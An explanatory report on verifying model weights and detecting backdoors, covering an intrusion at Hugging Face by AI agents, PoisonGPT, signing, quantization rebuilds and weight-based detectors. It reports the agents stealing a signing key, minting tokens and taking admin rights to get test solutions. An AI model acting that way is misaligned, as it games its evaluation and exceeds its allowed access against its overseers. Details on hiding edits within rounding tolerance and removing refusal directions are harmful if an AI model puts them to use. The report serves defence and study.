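Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that after an intrusion the company "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also says that the company's software supply chain, meaning its container images (software packaged to run on servers) and published packages, "was verified clean". The second claim is stronger, because verifying something requires comparing it with a standard and getting a match. The first means only that a search found no tampering, and its value depends on whether the search could have detected any. The disclosure doesn't describe how the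 company checked either the models or the software.

Hugging Face published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's detailed summary of it, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the container images and packages matched their expected digests, and a review of the source code found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows. The summary also lists models as unaffected, but doesn't explain how Hugging Face established this. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length from the company's own summary, including the sentence "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". The quoted passage doesn't explain how the models were checked either. On this evidence, Hugging Face has ruled out changes to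 its software more firmly than changes to the weights it hosts.

Three kinds of record could support a claim about the weights:

- **Write logs.** A storage system can record every change to a file, with the time and the credential that made it. If the log lists no suspicious write to a model file during the intrusion, that is good evidence, provided that the intruders couldn't edit the log and that investigators can tell a suspicious write from a normal one. The second condition is hard to meet here. According to noze, the agents stole a signing key and used it to issue themselves valid identity tokens.
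- **Commit history.** Each change to a repository on the hub normally appears as a commit, so a publisher could notice one that nobody on the team made. An intruder with direct access to the storage might be able to replace a file without creating a commit.
- **Stored digests.** Investigators can compute the digest of each model file again and compare it with the value on record from before the intrusion. A mismatch would reveal a changed weight however the intruder had made the change, as long as the intruder couldn't also change the record.

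Rerunning the hub's load-time scanners on every model would not have been a substitute, because they return the same result when only the weights change.

Other facts make tampering with models unlikely in this case. The agents wanted test solutions, and altering a stranger's model wouldn't have helped them get any. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. But they had more access than they used. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, stresses that the agents obtained write permissions, and that finding no unauthorised release doesn't show that nobody could have made one. The write access that noze describes was to source code, and neither noze nor Dubach reports write access to stored models. The agents also gained administrator rights over several internal clusters, however, and neither source explains whether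 those rights would have let them reach the weights.

### PoisonGPT

One well-known case did involve altered weights, and the company responsible announced it. In 2023 Mithril Security, which was developing a product to prove where models come from, edited the weights of the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of the real publisher, EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* describes the project as purely educational.

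They ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. This is plausible, but one ToxiGen result is weak evidence for it. The edit concerned the moon landing and the benchmark doesn't, so there was no reason to expect the score to change much. Asking the model who first walked on the moon would have exposed the edit at once, but an examiner who doesn't know which fact an attacker has changed would have to ask about all of them.

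For a user who mistook the repository for EleutherAI's, this fully counted as weight tampering because EleutherAI hadn't authorised the change. But the deception was milder than the name suggests. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the page disclosed that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but not that the model would give false answers.

According to Huynh and Hardouin, Hugging Face disabled the repository because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious. No scanner or benchmark led to its removal. If Mithril had kept quiet, people might still have noticed the lookalike name, but they would have had much less reason to examine a copy with an unremarkable name.

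### Are tampered weights rare?

None of these reports, which run to the end of November 2026, contains a confirmed case in which a malicious actor altered a model's weights and published them on a hub. The closest is PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. The reports are not a complete record of incidents, so a case may exist elsewhere. Even if there is no known case, it doesn't follow that tampered weights are rare.

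How far that follows depends on the chance that a tampered model would come to light. Call this chance *d*, and suppose that it is the same for every tampered model and that each discovery is independent of the others. If a hub has *N* tampered models, the probability that nobody has found any of them is

(1 − *d*)^*N*.

When this probability is very small, the lack of known cases is good evidence that *N* is smaller. The table shows the number of tampered models at which the probability of finding none falls below 5%.

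| Chance that a tampered model comes to light (*d*) | Number of tampered models needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

For the large searches, *d* is close to the bottom of the table because Hugging Face's import checks ignore tensor values and gguf-radar looks for harm in other parts of the file. If these were the only ways to discover tampered models, the record would look the same whether there were ten or ten thousand.

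Tampering may also come to light when a user notices strange answers, a publisher compares a copy with the original, or an attacker boasts. So *d* is probably above zero, but there is reason to think it is low. Stolen passwords give a victim a reason to investigate, and malware leaves files and network connections to trace. Altered weights leave wrong answers, which language models often give without tampering. If the attacker has added a backdoor, the wrong answers appear only when the trigger does.

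A better argument for rarity is that attackers have little reason to retrain a model when they can reach the same goal more easily. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter and the Roblox pages wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, which a script could steal directly. Altered weights can only change what a model outputs, so a thief who used them would also need other software, or a person, to act on that output. Mir2k and timdedid's attacks did depend on the model's output, but they could get the output they wanted by editing a few lines of the template.

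This gives some reason to expect few cases, at least from thieves. It applies less to attackers who want a model to spread a particular falsehood or write insecure code for one company. They want to control the model's output, and may find a change that leaves no suspicious text in the template worth the extra work. The easier routes may also become harder as hubs get better at blocking them.

The known cases also misrepresent what attackers prefer, because they include only the attacks that somebody found. Suppose attackers published 1,000 repositories with malicious scripts and 100 with altered weights, and investigators found half of the first group and 1% of the second. The public record would contain 500 cases with scripts and one with weights, so scripts would seem 500 times as common as altered weights when they were actually ten times as common.

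## Hashes, signatures and comparison with a known-good copy

An examiner can detect changed weights directly from a file by comparing it with a reference copy (a copy of the weights the examiner already trusts) or with the digest of one. Unlike a load-time scan, a digest check would reveal the earlier edit that turned 1.0 into 1.0078125.

### Checking a digest

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a digest of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. A check has four steps:

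1. The publisher computes the model file's digest and publishes it.
2. The user downloads the file and gets the digest by a separate route.
3. The user computes the digest of the downloaded file.
4. The user compares the two digests.

If the digests differ, the bytes differ, but the user can't tell why. The download may have stopped early, the publisher may have released a new version, someone may have converted the file, or an attacker may have edited it. The user also can't tell how much has changed, because about half of the digest's bits change whether one bit of the file is altered or the whole file is replaced.

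If the digests match, the user has the exact file that the digest describes. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't make the file benign, and that a digest is evidence of origin only if the user has reason to believe the digest is genuine. An attacker who can replace a model on a web page can usually replace the digest beside it too, and the two will then match. A digest that the user saved before the attack is much better evidence.

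Hugging Face stores digests of the files on its Hub, and its `hf cache verify` command checks a user's local files against them. The command lists the files in the repository, looks for missing ones, and computes and compares checksums (Hugging Face, 2025). For large files, which normally include the weights, it compares SHA-256 digests, as a copy of the library's code at GeneNetwork shows. This can catch a damaged download or a later change on the user's machine. But the Hub supplies both the file and the digest, so the command can't detect tampering if an intruder has replaced both.

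### Signing a list of digests

A signature lets the user check a digest without a separate trusted route for each new model. The publisher keeps a private key secret and makes a public key available to anyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

A model usually consists of several files, so a publisher needs to sign all of them together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file with its digest, and a single signature that covers the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model files don't change. The reference software's README, *model transparency*, describes the signed content as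 a list of file path and digest pairs.

To verify a model, the software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digest of each file and compares the results with those in the manifest. If an attacker changes a weight, the digest of the file containing it no longer matches. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the signature is no longer valid. The attacker can sign the new manifest with a different key, and software that accepts any valid signature would accept it. The user therefore has to specify whose signature to accept.

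This check can also catch attacks that don't change the weights, such as HiddenLayer's edits to `tokenizer.json`, because the manifest can include the tokenizer and the chat template.

OMS works with ordinary keys and certificates, and also with Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider instead of keeping a long-lived key. Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can inspect (*Sentry*, 2025). To verify a model, the user gives the signer's claimed identity, such as an email address, and the name of the identity provider, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. If someone steals a publisher's login and signs a model with it, a publisher who watches the log can notice a signature that nobody on the team made.

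A signature of this kind doesn't describe how the model was made. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, distinguishes it from a provenance record, which does, and a bill of materials, which lists the model's components, training datasets and parent models. Each of these can carry its own signature, but the signer of a provenance record can still lie about the training data. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, leaves users to decide whose claims to trust.

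### Who signs models

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the practice began in March 2025 and covers all NVIDIA-published models in its NGC Catalog. The current instructions, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, also say that the company signs all models it publishes there. On another page, however, NVIDIA says only that it has started signing models and aims to sign all of them eventually. Users can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for the "Signed" badge on its page.

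NVIDIA's instructions use a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model as their example. The user checks it with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that NVIDIA published these files. It doesn't show that the weights are the ones Meta released, and the user has to rely on NVIDIA for that. The instructions also tell the user to download the certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue server. An attacker who controlled that server could supply a false certificate along with a false model, though a user who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice.

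IBM signs all checkpoints of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Users verify them through Sigstore and must name an IBM email address as the expected signer, as IBM's *Signature verification* explains. IBM also warns users to check first that nobody has added, removed or modified any files in the folder. A check may therefore fail because of a stray text file, even if the weights are intact. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped to develop OMS, says that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it too.

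Publishers on Hugging Face can sign their commits with a tool called GPG. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the name on an unsigned commit doesn't prove who made it, because anyone can commit under another person's name. A signed commit appears as "Verified" if its signature matches a key on the publisher's account and "Unverified" if the site can't confirm the signature. The signature covers the weights indirectly, since a commit identifies the repository's files by their digests.

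Such a signature can be harder to check without relying on the website. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reported that their local check sometimes disagreed with the badge because they couldn't find some publishers' public keys.

### Rebuilding a conversion

Many people who run models on their own computers use a third party's quantized copies, which don't match the digests of the files that the developer signed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each transformation of a model requires a new measurement and a new signature.

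The third party can sign the converted file, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file too. The signature identifies the converter but doesn't link the file to the developer's weights.

An examiner can establish that link by repeating the conversion. Suppose a developer signs a 16-bit release and a third party publishes a 4-bit GGUF version. The examiner would then:

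1. verify the developer's signature on the 16-bit release;
2. find out which version of the conversion tool the third party used, and with what settings;
3. run the same conversion on the verified release;
4. compute a digest for each tensor in both 4-bit files and compare them;
5. expand any tensors that don't match back to ordinary numbers and subtract one version from the other.

Separate digests are useful because the conversion tool may write a local file path into the metadata. Two untampered files can then have different overall digests even though every weight is the same.

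In the last step, the examiner has to allow for rounding. Suppose a 4-bit format stores each of the four weights from PyTorch's example as a whole number from −7 to 7, which the user's software multiplies by a shared scale. The examiner's tool sets the scale to 0.0650, and the third party's tool set it to 0.0652.

| Original weight | Examiner's rebuild | Honest file | Tampered file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
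| 0.1400 | 2 × 0.0650 = 0.1300 | 2 × 0.0652 = 0.1304 | 3 × 0.0652 = 0.1956 |
| 0.4563 | 7 × 0.0650 = 0.4550 | 7 × 0.0652 = 0.4564 | 7 × 0.0652 = 0.4564 |
| −0.0271 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.4406 | −7 × 0.0650 = −0.4550 | −7 × 0.0652 = −0.4564 | −7 × 0.0652 = −0.4564 |

The untampered file differs from the rebuild by at most 0.0014. The tampered file differs by 0.0656 in the first weight, almost 50 times as much, because changing a stored whole number moves the weight by a full step. Comparing the 4-bit files with the original weights instead would separate them much less clearly, since the untampered file differs by up to 0.0271 and the tampered one by up to 0.0556, about twice as much.

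Two conversions of the same model can choose different scales without any tampering, because processors round differently. llama.cpp, which many people use to make GGUF files, searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and this search involves many calculations of the form *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Others combine the two operations and round only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 by the first method (5.61 − 5.60) and 0.0088 by the second (5.6088 − 5.60). A small difference like this can make the search choose another scale.

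Liu and Tsai measured the effect by rebuilding published files. For one 4-bit file of the model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 335 tensors, the number of exact matches depended on both the processor and the recipe, meaning the choice of precision for each tensor:

| How they built the conversion tool | Tensors matching with the tool's standard recipe | Tensors matching with the publisher's recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
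| ARM processor, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| ARM processor, combined operations switched off | 260 | 335 |
| x86 processor, either setting | 260 | 335 |

The model's page named the format, Q4_K_M, but this publisher had used a nonstandard recipe for it. Liu and Tsai read the recipe from the header of the published file. With that recipe and the right build of the tool, every tensor matched.

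In their main test, they tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models and succeeded with seven on x86. They also rebuilt, on x86, both files they tried from a repository of an IBM Granite model and all 23 published formats of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The one failure in the main test was a file from an older version of the tool. The best of six builds matched only 170 of its 339 tensors. Another file from that version, in a separate pilot test, didn't match any of their four rebuilds. They attribute this to a build environment they couldn't identify and give no sign that anyone tampered with either file. So even when half of a file's tensors fail to match, the cause may be an unknown compiler setting.

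The examiner may also need the converter's own copy of the importance matrix, a file of statistics showing which weights most need to be accurate. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly, and using it changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the result.

Few publishers disclose enough for any of this. Among 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, Liu and Tsai found none that fully recorded how the publisher had built the conversion tool, and only 19 that named its version. Switching off the combined operations removed the differences between the two processors in all four formats they compared. The model's quality barely changed, with perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, going from 10.744 to 10.750. But as of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this the default.

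### How much an allowance for rounding can hide

If an exact rebuild isn't possible, the examiner has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Liu and Tsai measured each difference in units of the standard deviation of the tensor's weights. In a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights, an honest rebuild on another processor changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a stored number by one step changed a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much.

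This gap makes large-scale random tampering easy to detect. The researchers counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and flagged a model if it had more of these than any of their honest comparisons. The test caught every model in which they had randomly altered 0.2% of the weights. Below that level, about two million one-step edits could pass as rounding. An examiner who has to allow for more kinds of processor and compiler must tolerate even more.

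A deliberate attacker can do much better than random edits. Liu and Tsai raised the score of one chosen word by adjusting only the row of weights that represents it, keeping every change within 0.1 standard deviations. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests flagged it. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried but failed on "two plus two equals", so an attacker can't get every result this way. Still, the two successes show that small differences aren't necessarily harmless. Requiring an exact match would catch these edits, because changing even one bit changes the digest.

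Checking only a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the examiner rebuilds *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about

1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

when *k* is a small share of *N*. A 4-bit model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, the examiner has to check roughly 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is altered, the examiner has to check 95% of the file.

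Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a record of everything they used: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the tool's build and the files that don't contain weights. Other people could then repeat the conversion and publish whether they got the same result, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves.

### Measuring the weight difference

When two files don't match, the examiner can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. For each tensor, the weight difference is

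*D* = *W*′ − *W*,

where *W*′ is the suspect's tensor and *W* is the reference copy's. If *D* is zero everywhere, the tensor is unchanged. This is what the examiner should find after a simple change of format, such as from pickle to safetensors at the same precision, even though the two files have different digests.

The Frobenius norm of *D* measures the overall size of the difference. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *D*. For example, if *D* has the rows (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.04), its norm is √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.05. Dividing this norm by the norm of *W* gives the size of the change relative to the original weights.

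The rank measures how simple the pattern is. In this example the second row is twice the first, so a single row and a list of multipliers describe the whole matrix, and its rank is one. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one patterns and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The example has one, 0.05. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the Frobenius norm.

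A rank-one change can still affect every weight. Multiplying a column of 4,096 nonzero numbers by a row of 4,096 nonzero numbers produces a change to all 16,777,216 entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but that change has only one nonzero singular value. The table compares three changes of equal norm to a matrix of this size.

| Change | Entries changed | Frobenius norm | Largest singular value | Rank |
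| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 0.4096 to one weight | 1 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 | 1 |
| Add or subtract 0.0001 everywhere, in a rank-one pattern | 16,777,216 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 | 1 |
| Add or subtract 0.0001 everywhere, with random signs | 16,777,216 | 0.4096 | About 0.013 | Almost certainly 4,096 |

The examiner can't distinguish these changes by the norm alone. The rank doesn't separate the first from the second, so the examiner also needs the number of changed entries.

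These values apply before rounding. Saving the altered weights rounds each one to the nearest value the format can store. In bfloat16, values near 0.14 are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a stored weight of that size has no effect. Near 0.01 they are about 0.00006 apart, and most of the change survives. The saved difference therefore has one large singular value and many small ones, so it is no longer exactly rank one.

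A coarser format can hide the pattern completely. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a 4-bit conversion has steps of 0.27 standard deviations, the typical size that Liu and Tsai found. If the rounding errors are independent, the largest singular value of the error matrix is about 0.2. An examiner who subtracts the 16-bit original from a 4-bit copy could still see an edit with a singular value of 0.41, but not one a tenth as large. Converting the original to 4 bits in the same way before subtracting removes most of the rounding error.

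### Ordinary changes that look suspicious

Tanveer compared modified models with trusted copies and looked for rows of weights that had changed much more than the rest. One modified copy of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, had a backdoor involving about 0.0002% of the weights, in two tensors. The modified copy predicted the same next token as the original at every position tested in eight ordinary prompts. In the weight comparison, however, one row's change was 226 standard deviations from the average, far above the threshold of 3.

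The same kind of comparison also flagged a harmless model. Tanveer trained LoRA adapters with the same settings to make a backdoored version and a harmless version of a Llama model with three billion weights. Each version had changes in 196 tensors. The highest row scores were 14.64 for the backdoored version and 14.08 for the harmless one, so the rule flagged both. One model of each kind is too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but the result shows that an unusual difference isn't proof of an attack.

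A rank-8 LoRA adapter can't produce a difference of rank more than 8 before rounding, whatever its maker trained it to do. An adapter for Dutch mail and one that adds a backdoor to a spam filter may therefore both leave eight large singular values in the difference for each matrix.

Some people also openly publish edited models that no longer refuse requests. A common method finds a direction in the model's internal calculations that is associated with refusing, and then removes that direction from the weights. If *r* is a column of numbers of length one that represents the direction, the edit to each matrix is

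*W*′ = *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*,

where *r*ᵀ is the same numbers written as a row. The difference is the column *r* multiplied by a single row, −*r*ᵀ*W*, so it has rank one. Whether the file counts as tampered depends on whose name it carries, but the weight difference is the same either way.

A model may have a backdoor even if the differences between its weights and those of the known-good copy show no simple pattern, because an attacker can add a backdoor by ordinary training that changes all the weights. An examiner can use the differences to decide where to look, but needs other evidence to explain them, such as the publisher's description of the change or tests of what the model does.

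### Where comparison fails

Comparison requires a reference copy, and many models don't have a public one. Liu and Tsai couldn't obtain all of the original weights and importance data for 50 of the 198 repositories, even though they accepted the parent model's weights as the original for fine-tunes. The difference between a fine-tune's weights and its parent's would contain all of the legitimate training along with any tampering.

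*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes a score, calculated from the weights, for whether one model descends from another. The score is meant to recognise a descendant even after the common kinds of further training, which would change the file's digest. A malicious fine-tune is also a descendant of the original, so a high score can't rule one out.

A signature can't expose a backdoor that the publisher put there, as in the earlier spam filter, or one that someone else added before signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature would cover any unnoticed change an attacker had made earlier. An attacker who steals the publisher's key can also sign anything. Mithril Security could have signed PoisonGPT under its own name, and only a comparison with EleutherAI's weights would have revealed the edit.

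Rebuilding a conversion doesn't help against a publisher who prepared the original weights for an attack. Liu and Tsai describe an existing technique, Mind the Gap, in which the full-precision model is designed to misbehave only after quantization. An honest conversion produces the harmful model, and an examiner who repeats the conversion gets an identical one, so every digest matches.

A file check covers only the weights on disk at the time of the check. Someone could replace the file before the user loads it, or an attack such as Sleepy Pickle could alter the weights in memory. An attacker may also flip individual bits in a running machine's memory, and Liu and Tsai cite research in which a few well-chosen flips changed a model's behaviour. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time someone uses the model, including when it goes into an application. This leaves less time for an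 attacker to swap the file, but it can't detect a change made in memory after loading.

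## Experiments with detectors trained on clean and poisoned models

An examiner who has no reference copy can still check whether a model's weights resemble those of models with known backdoors. Researchers have trained detectors for this on collections of clean models and poisoned models, which are models the researchers have given a backdoor. The detectors test for backdoors, not unauthorised changes, so they should not flag harmless tampering such as the Dutch spam filter.

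### How to train a detector

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Train many clean models and many poisoned ones, and label each.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a short list of statistics.
3. Fit a classifier, a formula that turns the statistics into a suspicion score.
4. Choose a threshold, using models that played no part in the fitting.
5. Test the detector on further models that it has never seen.

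For adapters, the statistics often describe the singular values of *BA*, the change that the adapter makes to a weight matrix. Suppose two adapters each make a change of rank 4:

| Statistic | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular values | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.00 | 4.69 |
| Largest value as a share of the sum | 25% | 50% |
| Spectral entropy | 1.39 | 1.21 |

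The last two rows measure how concentrated the change is. Spectral entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …),

where *p*ᵢ is singular value *i* divided by the sum of all of them. It falls when a few patterns dominate. Some researchers expect a backdoor to have this effect, because "if this phrase appears, give this answer" is a much simpler rule than most tasks an adapter has to learn.

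A common classifier is logistic regression, which computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* + *c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + …))).

Each *x* is a statistic, measured in standard deviations above or below its average in the training models. Fitting the classifier means choosing the values of *b*, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on that best separate the two groups. If *b* is −1 and the only statistic has a coefficient of 2, a model whose statistic is 1.5 standard deviations above average scores 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

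### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in trained models. Work began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes rounds on image classification, language tasks, reinforcement learning and large language models. IARPA released datasets to researchers, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard, but the testers scored the teams' detectors on data the teams couldn't see.

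Hidden test data matters because a detector can easily overfit by learning peculiarities of its training models that have nothing to do with backdoors. A linear classifier that uses more statistics than there are training models can almost always fit their labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, far more than the number of models in any of these studies. Reese and colleagues therefore analyse overfitting among the programme's detectors.

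Several teams worked directly on the weights. The International Computer Science Institute used weight statistics, while SRI International trained networks to learn invariant features, which stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves many numbers in the file but leaves every output the same.

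Another approach used a linear detector, which multiplied each weight or statistic by a fixed coefficient and added up the results. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Huster and colleagues in which simple linear classifiers detected backdoors in several kinds of model. The classifiers achieved competitive accuracy without running the suspect model.

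According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models for which the teams had reference sets of comparable models. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces were statistically insignificant. Searching for the trigger by running the model took far more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew.

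Size can hide a backdoor. Suppose, for example, that the weights in a matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02 and a backdoor adds an unrelated change with a Frobenius norm of 0.4.

| Size of matrix | Norm before | Norm after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 64 | 1.280 | 1.341 | 4.8% |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 81.920 | 81.921 | 0.001% |

If the norms of clean models typically vary by 1%, the norm reveals the backdoor in the small matrix but not in the large one. A better statistic might still reveal it there, since a concentrated change can produce an unusual singular value, but the detector has to check the right matrix.

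Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them. The programme also found "natural trojans", which are vulnerabilities that models develop without an attacker. For example, a model whose training pictures always show cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut in much the same way as a deliberate trigger. A detector may therefore flag a model that has a real weakness even though nobody has tampered with its weights.

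### Perfect separation on three small models

Adapters should be easier to examine than whole models because an adapter file contains only the changes to the model's weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested this on adapters for Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, which are language models with two to three billion weights.

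They examined the changes to four attention matrices in layer 21. Attention is the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. For each matrix, they calculated five statistics: the largest singular value, its share of the sum of all singular values, the Frobenius norm, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much more extreme than the rest. This gave 20 numbers per adapter.

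For each model family, the researchers trained a separate logistic regression on 400 adapters and set its threshold with another 100. A fifth of these 500 adapters were poisoned. Either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" triggered each poisoned adapter's backdoor, and poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of that adapter's training data. The final test used 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per family. All three detectors classified every adapter correctly.

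No statistic worked best for every model family. The researchers tested each one alone and averaged the results over the four matrices. Kurtosis had an AUC of 0.979 for Llama but only 0.786 for Gemma, where spectral entropy did best, at 0.823. The norm was weak in all three families, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61. Separation also varied by layer, with layer 9 scoring 0.07 and layer 21 scoring 0.79 on a combined measure that ran from 0 to 1.

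In one experiment, the researchers could partly tell from the file what the backdoor did. They took the strongest pattern in one of the Llama matrices and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens most strongly associated with it. The attacks made the model produce a word beginning with "HACK", and in adapters with 5% poisoning, a matching token ranked about fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, the list usually contained no matching token, as with clean adapters. The full detector still flagged the adapters with 1% poisoning, so it didn't depend on finding such a token.

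The results are strong, but the test models closely resembled the training models. The same two kinds of trigger appeared in both sets, and the clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training the detectors. The paper also describes applying the LoRA changes at layer 21. If the adapters changed only that layer, they were unusual, because adapters on public hubs commonly change many layers.

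### Attacks missing from the training set

*PEFTGuard* (2024) keeps far more of the information in an adapter. It stacks the full changes to two attention matrices from every layer and feeds them to a neural network similar to an image classifier. For a Llama model with 32 layers, the input is about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. On Llama-2-7B adapters trained to sort news articles by topic, its accuracy ranged from 98.33% to 100%, depending on the attack, and its AUC was at least 0.996. It also reached 100% accuracy on two sets of adapters trained to follow instructions.

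In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker uses a method the detector hasn't seen. They compared PEFTGuard with their own smaller detector, Z-PEFT, using the collection of 13,300 adapters released with PEFTGuard. Z-PEFT describes each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) with 16 statistics, mostly about singular values. This reduces the 1.07 billion numbers to about 49,000, which a logistic regression uses to produce the score.

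The four attacks use different triggers. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence, RIPPLES uses rare words, Syntactic uses a sentence structure and StyleBkd uses a writing style. The table gives the AUC on news adapters, with PEFTGuard's result before the slash and Z-PEFT's after it.

| Attack in training | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
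| InsertSent | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.670 / 0.829 | 0.845 / 0.917 | 0.718 / 0.882 |
| RIPPLES | 0.851 / 0.903 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.828 / 0.776 | 0.795 / 0.894 |
| Syntactic | 0.892 / 0.880 | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.849 / 0.959 |
| StyleBkd | 0.965 / 0.952 | 0.662 / 0.872 | 0.986 / 0.996 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

When the attack was the same in training and testing, both detectors were almost perfect. When the attacks differed, the average AUC was 0.82 for PEFTGuard and 0.87 for Z-PEFT. Almost all of these results are well above chance, so some of what the detectors learned applies to other attacks. But the results vary widely, and an examiner who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which result applies. Even the tests with different attacks used the same task and base model in training and testing.

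Pitzalis and colleagues also tried the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, and it achieved an AUC between about 0.37 and 0.64. It did little better when the training and test attacks were the same, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole explanation for the poor results. The version they describe uses only five statistics and combines the attention matrices, so they didn't test the 20-number detector that had separated all the clean adapters from the poisoned ones. They also used different adapters, and a statistic that works for one layer of one benchmark may not work on another.

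The accuracy figures in the same study need caution because the researchers set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but an examiner on a public hub doesn't know that number. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it avoids this problem.

### The same attack on a larger model

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, repeated one attack on several base models. The adapters trained a language model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs meant to override a model's instructions. A poisoned adapter classified a malicious prompt as benign when the prompt followed the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. On Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 normal ones was enough for a 100% attack success rate,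 and the adapter still classified about 96% of ordinary prompts correctly.

Lelle calculated the typical change per weight in each of the 196 matrices that an adapter altered. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, this is

*s* = ‖*BA*‖ / √(*mn*),

where ‖*BA*‖ is the Frobenius norm of the change. He then took the standard deviation of the 196 values, which is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. In four clean adapters it was between 102.4 and 105.2 millionths, and in 30 poisoned ones it was between 106.2 and 111.9. The two groups didn't overlap, so the AUC was 1.000.

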